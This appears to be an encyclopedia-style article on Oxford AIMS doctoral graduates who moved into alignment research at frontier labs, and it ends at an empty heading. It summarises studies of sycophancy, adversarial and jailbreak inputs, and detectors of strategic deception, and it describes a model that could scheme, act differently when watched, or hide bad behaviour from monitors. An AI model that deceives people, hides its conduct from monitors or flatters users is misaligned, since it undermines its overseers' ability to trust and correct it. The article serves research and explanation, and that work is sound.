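# Oxford AIMS graduates in alignment research at frontier AI labs

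## The AIMS doctoral centre and the graduates who joined lab safety teams

The Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) is a four-year doctoral programme at the University of Oxford. Its students learn machine learning, robotics and related engineering, and most go on to work in fields such as robotics, computer vision or finance. At least three graduates took safety research jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic, and Lewis Smith and Samuel Albanie joined Google DeepMind. Much of their work there concerns alignment, making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. During their doctorates, Sharma and Smith worked largely on probability and uncertainty, and Albanie on computer vision.

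### A taught year, then a research group

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supports the centre together with companies that sponsor students. On the AIMS Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) alumni page, Albanie recalls starting in 2014 unsure what to work on. That was the first intake, since the directors counted 2024/25 as the eleventh full year in the AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2024/2025*. They also reported more than 300 applications. The usual figure of about a dozen places comes from a foreword of around 2020 that still appears in the newer reviews. It looks about right, since the AIMS CDT's *Our Students* lists 13 names for 2017, 10 for 2019 and 12 for 2025.

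Florian Jaeckle, who entered in the same year as Smith, describes a first year of two taught terms and two "mini-projects", short pieces of research with different supervisors. Henry Kenlay, who also entered that year, used the mini-projects to try out two possible directions for a doctorate. Students choose a supervisor and a group only after these projects, and former students praise this freedom more than almost anything else about the programme. "AIMS training" therefore covers both a common first year and about three years inside a research group that has its own supervisor and problems, and many members who were never part of AIMS.

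The centre organises its teaching around machine learning, robotics and vision, cyber-physical systems (sensor networks, for example), and control and verification. The applications it names are cities, extreme environments and health. Alignment is not among the themes, though some of the modules come close to it. The list in the AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2023/2024* has sixteen titles, and the list for the following year is the same. Three bear most directly on safety:

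- Data Estimation and Inference, which by its title covers drawing conclusions from imperfect data.
- Systems Verification. To verify a system, in this sense, is to prove mathematically that it meets a specification, where testing would only sample its behaviour.
- Autonomous Systems Safety and Governance.

The same lists include Privacy and Security, Reinforcement Learning, and a course on cooperative AI. But they cover 2023 to 2025, and the courses may have been different when Albanie, Smith and Sharma did their taught years in 2014, 2017 and 2019. Sasha Salter, who arrived in 2016, remembers verification as part of the first year, so that subject was taught well before 2023. It is unclear whether Sharma or Smith took a course on safety and governance.

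### Uncertainty and robustness

A few ideas from this branch of machine learning come up again and again in the graduates' work. An ordinary neural network turns an input, say a photograph, into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training settles on a single value for each. Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training data about as well, though, and on a new photograph they might give different answers. A Bayesian neural network keeps those alternatives in play. It holds a probability distribution over the weights, and its prediction is an average over that distribution:

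p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y a possible answer, D the training data and w one complete setting of the weights. The first term under the integral is the probability that this setting gives to the answer. The second is how plausible the setting is, given the data.

Suppose such a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and someone shows it a lizard. Some plausible settings of the weights may give a high probability to "cat" and others to "dog". Their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. If the picture is instead a badly blurred cat, every setting may give even odds, and no amount of extra training data will restore the missing detail. A network with one fixed set of weights might give fifty-fifty in both cases, so users couldn't tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart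 from that number.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for networks of any useful size, so researchers approximate it, and much Oxford theory deals with how far the approximations can be trusted. A medical benchmark on the *Lewis Smith* page of OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group led by Yarin Gal, shows the practical appeal. Smith and other members of the group set up a test in which a network screens photographs of retinas for diabetic eye disease and refers the patient to an expert whenever its prediction is uncertain. Confident errors are dangerous in that setting, but a model that refers the right cases is useful even if it makes many mistakes on its own.

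Robustness, a related idea, is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. The best-known failure is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If a network's epistemic uncertainty were reliable, it ought to rise on such an input, and the model could flag the input instead of giving a wrong answer. Smith worked on detecting adversarial examples this way early in his doctorate. The labs face a similar problem with jailbreaks, inputs that attackers use to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

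### From Oxford to the labs

Sharma came to AIMS in 2019 from an engineering degree at Cambridge, where his master's project combined approximate Bayesian inference with privacy. In his entry on the AIMS CDT student list, he named probabilistic machine learning as his particular interest and also listed AI ethics, safety and policy. His interest in safety therefore predated AIMS.

Sharma spent the first part of his doctorate building Bayesian models to estimate how much public measures other than drugs and vaccines had slowed the spread of COVID-19. Governments often brought in several measures within days of each other, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Bayesian models suit this problem because they give a range for each effect. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies received the work. Sharma then moved on to faster training and Bayesian neural networks, and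 finally to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of truth.

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He led the company's Safeguards Research Team from its launch in 2025. The team worked on keeping people from misusing Anthropic's models, including for biological weapons.

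Sharma's last day was 9 February 2026. Hawley (2026) printed his resignation letter in full in *A 'World in Peril'*. Sharma wrote that the world is in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and that human wisdom has to grow as fast as human power. He also wrote that, during his time at Anthropic, he had often noticed how difficult people find it to act on their values. He wanted work that felt fully in keeping with his integrity, and mentioned writing, coaching, community building and perhaps a poetry degree, but did not name a new employer.

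Some coverage made Sharma's letter sound more critical than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) describes the safety team as facing constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma was writing about the organisation as a whole, and said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in wider society. He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse, and he thanked his colleagues for their willingness to make difficult decisions. It would be a stretch to read the letter as a whistleblower's, though it is hardly an endorsement of the company.

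Smith's route was more conventional. He studied physics at Manchester, where his final project was on algorithms for spotting pulsars, and entered AIMS in 2017. His entry on the student list mentions programming, statistics and machine learning, but not safety. From 2017 to 2022 he was a doctoral student at OATML under Gal. The group's profile of him also lists him as a member of AIMS, and gives his main interests as the reliability and robustness of learning algorithms, Bayesian methods, and the automatic learning of structure in data. Much of his work was applied. He helped build a flood detector small enough to run on a satellite, and worked on classifying galaxies and estimating the uncertainty of predictions about a particle accelerator's beam.

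At Google DeepMind, Smith moved to interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained network. The evidence for this role is his author page, *Lewis Smith*, on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work. His posts there include the interpretability team's account of how it changed strategy in 2025, moving away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards more practical problems. The posts show that he was with the team in late 2025, but not whether he was still there a year later.

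Albanie fits the pattern least well, because his doctoral work was on convolutional networks rather than Bayesian methods or adversarial inputs. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer vision researcher, supervised his thesis, *Some Applications of Context to Convolutional Neural Networks*. Convolutional networks detect the same small patterns all over an image, and for years they were the standard tool of computer vision. Albanie says on the AIMS CDT alumni page that he got interested in them during his first year and stayed in Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher because they were still a lot of fun.

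He then became an assistant professor at Cambridge. By 2024 he was publishing on how to test language models. One paper, which he wrote with the AIMS student Aleksandar Shtedritski and others and which is listed in the AIMS CDT review, used a stream of Wikipedia edits and of notes that X users attach to misleading posts. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, lists him in its profile *Samuel Albanie* as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. The profile is undated, so he probably still holds that position in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

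### Sebastian Farquhar, who was not at AIMS

Sebastian Farquhar of Google DeepMind is not an AIMS graduate, though he is sometimes grouped with them. The University of Oxford's *Sebastian Farquhar* and OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar* both place him in the doctoral centre for Cyber Security, a separate programme. Some of the confusion may come from Gregory Farquhar, who appears in the 2015 cohort on the AIMS student list.

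Farquhar is still useful as the nearest thing to a comparison case. He did his doctorate in the same group as Smith, under the same supervisor and in the same years. The two wrote papers together on approximating Bayesian neural networks, and both worked on the eye-disease benchmark. In 2022, he published a method with Sharma, Jan Brauner and others that speeds up training by picking out examples a model has not yet learned but can usefully learn from. He joined DeepMind's safety team the same year. MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*, also undated, describes him as a senior research scientist on DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team.

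So Smith and Farquhar had nearly everything in common except the AIMS taught year. If their later research is similar, the group looks like a better explanation than the programme. This is weak evidence, since there is only one person on each side of the comparison. Farquhar had also worked in technology policy, including AI policy, before he joined the group, and OATML lists medium- and long-term AI safety among his interests. He may well have started on the path to DeepMind before his doctorate.

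### How unusual the path is

The student lists for 2015 to 2021, the cohorts with a fair chance of finishing by 2026, contain more than eighty names. Documents confirm both AIMS membership and a safety post at a frontier lab for two of them, Sharma and Smith, and for Albanie, from the year before the lists begin. There may be others whose profiles omit one of these facts. Logan Graham of Anthropic, for instance, has an Oxford doctorate in engineering, but his published biography does not mention AIMS, so this count excludes him.

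The AIMS CDT alumni page has 34 profiles, which give a fair idea of where graduates usually go. Max Igl went to the self-driving company Waymo, Siddartha Ghoshal designs trading strategies for Shell, and Yuki Asano took an assistant professorship in computer vision in Amsterdam. Two of the 34, Leonard Berrada and Ankush Gupta, went to DeepMind. Their theses were on optimisation and on computer vision, and neither mentions safety work.

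Some alumni studied the subjects that seem to lead to lab safety work but took other jobs. Andrea Patane wrote a thesis on adversarial robustness and stayed in Oxford as a researcher. Jaeckle studied how to verify that a network withstands adversarial attacks, then moved to medical imaging at Cambridge. Adam Cobb wrote his thesis on scaling up Bayesian neural networks, then joined a research laboratory in Washington. Kenlay went from the robustness of graph-based learning to designing antibodies. Training in uncertainty or robustness evidently doesn't lead people to alignment by itself. Something else must also play a part, perhaps an earlier interest like Sharma's, colleagues, or a job offer at the right moment.

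Some AIMS people work on safety outside the labs. Brauner, a trained doctor from Sharma's cohort, titled his thesis *From Public Health to AI Safety* and now works for the European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. Oliver Sourbut, of the 2022 cohort, went to work on autonomous systems at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. James Fox, another 2019 entrant, had worked at a Cambridge centre on existential risk before he arrived. On the University of Oxford's page *James Fox*, he gives safe and beneficial AI as his motivation but lists no lab post.

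Interest in AI safety is easier to find among newer students. In the 2025 cohort, Avi Semler wants to work on AI governance and monitoring models' written reasoning, Tom Bush has been studying interpretability, and Evzen Wybitul came to Oxford specifically for AI safety after a project with a Google DeepMind researcher. In December 2025, the centre advertised a fully funded four-year studentship with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to the AIMS CDT's news page, *Educating the next generation of AI researchers*.

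## Theoretical work, from uncertainty in neural networks to plans for AGI safety

Smith's early work with Gal, in two papers from March and June 2018, used a model's uncertainty to flag adversarial examples. Later experiments have seriously weakened the case for this approach, but the papers are a good record of the mathematics Smith used before he joined Google DeepMind.

### Measuring what a network does not know

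Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared several ways of putting a number on a network's uncertainty. A common choice is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has probability 1 and highest when all answers are equally likely. Entropy can't separate the lizard from the blurred cat, because the averaged prediction may be fifty-fifty for both. Mutual information can. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of each sampled network's prediction:

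I = H[ average of p(y | x, w) ] − average of H[ p(y | x, w) ]

Both averages are over weight settings w that fit the training data. Suppose there are two such settings, equally plausible, and the picture is the lizard. One network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each network's own prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.37. For the blurred cat, both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.5, so the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

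The formula also has an inherent weakness. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If an attacker finds an image on which every sampled network gives the same wrong answer with near certainty, both values fall almost to zero and the image goes undetected.

Smith and Gal sampled their networks using dropout, which takes little compute and switches off a random selection of a network's units on each run. They ran a classifier of cat and dog photographs 20 times per image and tried to tell attacked photographs from clean or merely noisy ones. Their score was the chance that a random attacked image ranks as more uncertain than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. Mutual information scored between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the attack. Entropy scored below 0.5 in all six tests and below 0.08 in four of them, so the network was usually more certain about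 attacked photographs than about natural ones.

The choice of measure therefore mattered a great deal, though a score of 0.73 still indicates a poor detector. The attacks also succeeded more often with dropout on than off (90% against 76% in one test), which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that dropout makes networks harder to attack.

### A theorem about ideal networks

In the second paper, Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, asked what would make adversarial examples impossible. They imagined a Bayesian network that gives every training image its correct label with probability 1, and assumed that no training image carries two labels. The network also has to meet two conditions:

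1. Its answer stays the same under every change that leaves the true label alone, such as moving the cat a little to the left. Each training image then stands in for all its harmless variations.
2. Its epistemic uncertainty rises fast enough as inputs get further from the training images and their variations.

The definition of "fast enough" depends on a small number ε, say 0.1. A prediction is confident if its probability is above 1 − ε or below ε. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so around each training image there is a small ball of similar images that get the same label with confidence. The second condition requires the mutual information to exceed H(ε) everywhere outside these balls. For ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.325 nats.

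An input inside one of the balls gets the label of the training image at its centre. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds H(ε). The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large, so the probability must lie between ε and 1 − ε. The network is therefore either right or unsure. The lizard, at 0.37 nats, falls just within the unsure range.

The first condition keeps the network useful. Without it, a network could pass by rejecting every input that wasn't nearly identical to one it had already seen. Gal and Smith illustrated this with a network that has to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lies on. If the network's answer doesn't change under rotation, one training point from each sphere is enough to cover both spheres.

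The proof is sound, but the second condition already assumes most of the conclusion. Gal and Smith said they had not shown that any such network exists. Nobody can list all the changes that leave a real photograph's label unchanged, and practical approximations don't raise the uncertainty everywhere they should. On handwritten digits, Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from any training image where a dropout network was certain about meaningless scribbles. Combining several dropout networks closed some of them, and raised the detection score on the cat and dog images from 0.63 to 0.77.

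Results were better with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower way to sample weights that researchers treat as the gold standard for small networks. With this method, a strong attack changed the network's answer on 32% of images, not far above the 23% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the figures were 97% and 3%. In 2018, it was reasonable to conclude that better sampling would bring real networks close to the ideal.

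In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) trained Bayesian networks by four methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and broke all of them with fairly simple attacks. Detection failed even when the attacks were designed only to cause a wrong answer, not to hide the network's uncertainty. They also re-examined earlier claims of robustness, including Smith and Gal's detection results, and attributed the favourable findings to implementation errors. The theorem applies only to an ideal network, so experiments on real networks can't contradict it, but it also gives no assurance about any network that people use.

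### How much randomness a network needs

Sharma's main theoretical paper from his doctorate, *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), questions whether every weight in a Bayesian network has to be uncertain, as the textbook version requires. In a partly stochastic network, most weights are fixed and only a few vary at random. Sharma wrote the paper with Farquhar and other colleagues, and AIMS funded his part of the work.

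They proved that a network whose answer consists of n numbers can match any continuous distribution of answers as closely as one likes with only n random biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input). In principle, one random bias would be enough to forecast tomorrow's temperature with a full spread of probabilities.

The proof joins two known results. The first is that any rule assigning a distribution of answers to each input x can be rewritten as an ordinary function of x and some independent random noise η:

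y = f(η, x)

Each draw of η gives a new sample of the answer. The second result is that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. So if the noise and the input both reach a hidden layer intact, the layers after it can approximate f without adding any randomness.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous and that the noise enters before the last layer. This generally excludes networks with randomness only in the last layer, the most popular shortcut, except in classification. The theorem also doesn't cover the textbook Bayesian network, because a layer in which everything is random can destroy information about the input. It proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

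Sharma and his co-authors therefore ran experiments on eight datasets with four approximation methods, and found no consistent benefit from making the whole network random. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the fully random network classified 77.7% correctly. An ordinary network got 79.3% and a network with randomness only in its first layer got 79.5%, a difference too small to show that either is better.

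They also re-examined another team's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples, which had taken 512 specialised chips to produce. Three independent runs should give nearly the same predictions if each has explored all the plausible weight settings. All three agreed on 90% of ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. So even the gold-standard method was unreliable on unusual inputs, where the 2018 theorem requires accurate uncertainty. This leaves open whether a truly ideal network would have withstood Feng and colleagues' attacks, but it makes such a network seem even harder to achieve.

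Sharma and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for networks that behave well and stop treating full Bayesian inference as the goal. Sharma's later work at Anthropic takes a similar approach, but his research on sycophancy does not use the theorem.

### Whether a detector could find deception

At Google DeepMind, Smith returned to detection, this time of strategic deception. Safety researchers worry that a model could plan to mislead people and adjust the plan to what they believe and whether they are watching. Such a model might behave perfectly in every test, so many researchers hope to detect deception by examining the model's internals. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Smith and a co-author argue that they first need to understand how two kinds of description fit together. "Deceptive" describes a system in terms of beliefs and aims, while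 interpretability describes it in terms of mechanisms.

Some language models have a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that reliably makes them refuse a request, so a program can detect refusal from that one pattern. Smith and his co-author call this a simple correspondence, and they think a lot of interpretability work relies on the unstated assumption that every important state has one. But deception might consist of many simpler states, each with its own mechanism. A network might also hold the same fact in several overlapping forms and use different ones depending on how someone phrases the question.

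The hardest possibility is that there is no separate thing to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be said to know that one move beats another, but that knowledge comes from the search as a whole and isn't held in any single variable. The post compares this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

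Smith and his co-author suggest studying the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling the user, modelling oneself and reasoning out of sight. These abilities probably already exist in some form, so researchers can experiment on them without waiting for a model that schemes. Citing Sharma's work, they say sycophancy doesn't count as strategic deception, because a purely sycophantic model would not change its behaviour with the circumstances. They admit they aren't sure what the research programme should be if some of the necessary abilities turn out to be like the chess program's knowledge.

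Several readers thought the post went too far. As a shortcut, one proposed finding where the model stores its belief in some fact and raising an alarm whenever it states the opposite. The reader argued that this would catch every intentional lie, including strategic deception. Smith doubted that a method that works for "Paris is the capital of France" would also work for "this safeguard is adequate". He also pointed out that someone can mislead by saying whatever the listener wants to hear, without caring whether it is true. Another reader expected partial solutions to be very useful in practice. One of the authors replied that the post had perhaps been overconfident, and that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, might not need a theory of how deception arises. But training a probe requires examples of lies, and to label them someone must decide what the model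 believed.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) developed this last point, arguing that researchers lack the labelled examples they need to test a detector. In 2018, by contrast, Smith and Gal could make as many attacked photographs as they liked and always knew which they were.

Later experiments partly support both sides. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a single probe for all types of deception improved the detection score by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type after the fact improved it by 0.108. The score is on the same kind of scale as the one for Smith's cats and dogs. These results make a universal signature of deception look unlikely, but useful partial detectors seem possible without a full theory. Anthropic researchers noted in a 2026 post on lie detectors that a model can conceal a great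 deal without saying anything false, which supports Smith's answer to the proposed shortcut.

The original post has no experiments, so it can't show that deception lacks a simple signature. It does show that finding one for refusal is a weak reason to expect one for deception. Like Smith's doctoral work, the post concerns how to tell from inside a model that its output shouldn't be trusted, but it doesn't reuse the methods, and nothing in its argument is Bayesian.

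### Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. It defines AGI as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper has 30 authors. Albanie and Farquhar are among the 23 "core contributors", but Smith is not on the list, which is alphabetical and doesn't show who wrote what.

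The plan rests on four assumptions about how such systems will arrive:

- Nothing fundamental stops AI at the human level. People will eventually be unable to check its work unaided, so AI has to help with the checking.
- Powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030. The authors therefore prefer defences that developers can quickly add to current training methods.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development. Safety work may then have to rely on AI as well.
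- Progress is roughly continuous. General abilities don't make large sudden jumps when the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually.

The plan covers two dangers in detail. The first is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The company tests whether the model has dangerous abilities. If it does, the defences include training it to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting its weights from theft. Testers then try to break these defences, and they get extra advantages because a real attacker might put in more effort.

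In the plan, misalignment means that a model knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The first line of defence is to train the model not to do this, using AI to help people judge its behaviour and working out which situations the training must cover. The second assumes that this training has failed, so it limits the model's access and monitors it constantly, as a company would with an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues warn against casually using the monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

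The plan's link to Oxford is weak. It includes uncertainty estimation, the subject of Farquhar's doctoral work, among several techniques that could strengthen the main defences, but there is no evidence that he added it. Albanie's research on convolutional networks has no obvious counterpart in the plan, though his current field, scalable oversight, matches the first line of defence. Albanie discussed the plan in July 2025 on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI. The longest part of the interview, nearly 15 minutes, was about whether the current approach to building AI will continue, and a later part covered his own thinking about technical safety.

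The rest of the plan depends most on the assumption of continuity, because it lets researchers test defences on today's models and expect the results to carry over to slightly stronger ones. As an example of discontinuity, Shah and colleagues describe a single jump from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They write that after such a jump, they would very likely find they had failed to foresee some major problem.

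Faster progress would not by itself contradict continuity as the plan defines it, because that assumption concerns progress relative to inputs, and the plan explicitly places no limit on speed in calendar time. If AI does more of the research, research effort rises, and the plan's third assumption would lead one to expect faster progress. But nobody has a good measure of research effort when much of it comes from AI, so almost any speed-up can be explained as a rise in inputs. Only a sudden jump with no matching rise in inputs would count clearly against continuity.

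The plan could still fail if AI progresses too quickly, even if that progress is continuous. Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, said in an interview quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead. If progress became twice as fast, five years' worth of new abilities would arrive in two and a half. Shah expects to see problems coming, because researchers can already work on difficulties such as supervising superhuman systems. Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, objected that success in aligning today's models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. Shah acknowledges some risk that methods will stop working once AI systems become powerful enough to take over.

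## Controlled experiments on sycophancy, false answers, reward hacking and interpretability

Google DeepMind's plan relies on people, with help from AI, to judge a model's behaviour well enough to train it. Sharma's best-known paper examined one way those judgements go wrong. He led the work at Anthropic in 2023, while still a doctoral student, with support from AIMS.

### Sycophancy and human preferences

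To turn a language model into an assistant, companies commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict which answer people will choose. The assistant then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether this process encourages sycophancy. They gave four tasks to five assistants of the time (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2):

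- Comment on a text. Feedback was warmer when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. Claude 2 praised an argument about the Sun's colour to a user who liked it, and told a user who disliked it that the same argument had a flawed premise.
- Stand by an answer. When the user doubted the answer and asked if the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 changed it on 86% of questions and GPT-4 on 32%. Changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse.
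- Ignore a bad hint. A wrong suggestion, even from a user who admitted to being very unsure, lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
- Discuss a poem that the user credits to the wrong poet. The assistants could all name the real poets when asked, but they often went along with the mistake.

Sharma then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred:

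P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the strength of its feature's effect, and σ turns the total into a probability. If the answers differ only in how well they match the user's beliefs, and that feature has an α of 0.24, people choose the one that matches them better 56% of the time.

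The regression was Bayesian, so Sharma reused his doctoral methods. He started with a distribution centred on zero for each α, which treats every feature as equally likely to help or hurt, and drew 6,000 samples of plausible values with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. To check how much an unmeasured influence could distort the results, he hid known features from the model and fitted it again. The closest parallel is his COVID-19 research, which also had to separate the effects of several things that tend to occur together.

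No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what such a model learns. But the analysis used existing data with labels from GPT-4, and it can't prove that the preference for agreement caused the assistants' behaviour.

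A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These judges couldn't look anything up and didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so people who do hold them might prefer sycophantic answers even more often.

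Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds measured. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues therefore concluded only that human preferences were part of the cause.

That cautious conclusion has held up fairly well. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. Models with only pretraining rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training dropped answers. The further training starts with examples of good answers and uses preferences only later, so preferences are probably not the whole explanation. When the user named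 an alternative, most of these models dropped firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones.

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object that sycophancy researchers do not study how people perceive the answers. The objection applies to Sharma's experiment, in which judges chose between answers but did not say whether either felt like flattery. It matters less when an assistant abandons a correct fact, which is a failure whether or not the user notices.

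### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Smith's most influential experiment at Google DeepMind had a negative result. It concerned sparse autoencoders, which many interpretability researchers hoped would reveal the concepts a model uses. When a language model reads a word, its internal activity at any one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, with nearly every entry at zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

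a = f(Wx + b), x̂ = Va + c

Here x is the model's activity, a is the long list of features and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The function f removes weak signals. Training sets W, V, b and c, rewarding accurate rebuilding and penalising active features. Ideally, each feature stands for something people can name, such as a mention of dogs.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the tool on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma 2. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test included two jailbreaks that were absent from training, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

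The simplest detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. The other detectors could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Smith and the team expected these to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector with few features is less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder features. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

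Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests. A linear probe that read the rebuilt activity x̂ instead of x scored 0.048 lower on those requests, but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

The features did help expose misleading clues in the training data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the final scores slightly understate the value of sparse autoencoders.

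The team then stopped prioritizing basic research on the method. One author wrote in the comments that this experiment alone would not have justified such a large change. Other groups had reported similar failures, and the few successes seemed contrived. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting misleading patterns in data. An Anthropic team had found that the autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse, but the team combined information across a prompt in a way that made little difference in Smith's test.

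The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a detector with few features work better on new data, so the failure is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders don't find real concepts. He also thought that losing to a plain classifier should lower people's hopes for interpretability in general. Another reader pointed out that "harmful" was the researchers' category, and the model's nearest concept might differ slightly from it. A feature could then describe the model accurately and still do badly on the test. This reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse.

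These are good objections to treating the result as a verdict on what sparse autoencoders find, but they are weaker objections to the team's decision about where to spend its time. A safety team wants to detect harmful requests as people define them, and a probe that needed little compute already did that almost perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds newer evidence that the features themselves are unreliable. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variation in that data.

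The team's later "pragmatic" interpretability follows the same reasoning, judging methods by whether they help with a practical problem. Smith also helped find a use for sparse autoencoders that doesn't require a complete account of a model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025), with Smith as fourth of five authors, used autoencoder features to analyse large collections of text. The researchers ran each document through Llama 3.3 and recorded the highest value that each of about 65,000 features reached anywhere in the document. The text could come from any source, including models whose internals are secret.

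They tested the method on four tasks: finding differences between collections of texts, finding unexpected correlations, grouping documents, and searching by properties such as tone. When they compared answers from ten leading models, they found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions unusually often. The method found larger differences than a language model reading the texts directly, an approach that cost two to eight times as much. When they searched for text in which a model is stuck in a loop, the method found repetitive output, while a standard search method returned a document about loops.

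The most useful case for safety involved Tulu 3, an open model. In its training data, the features linked certain mathematics questions to answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues wrote new questions and confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned this pattern, which also appeared in its answers to some coding questions. They acknowledge that the method can find only what its features represent, and that it costs more to run than standard text embeddings. Most of the real-world findings also depend on another language model to confirm them.

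### Semantic entropy

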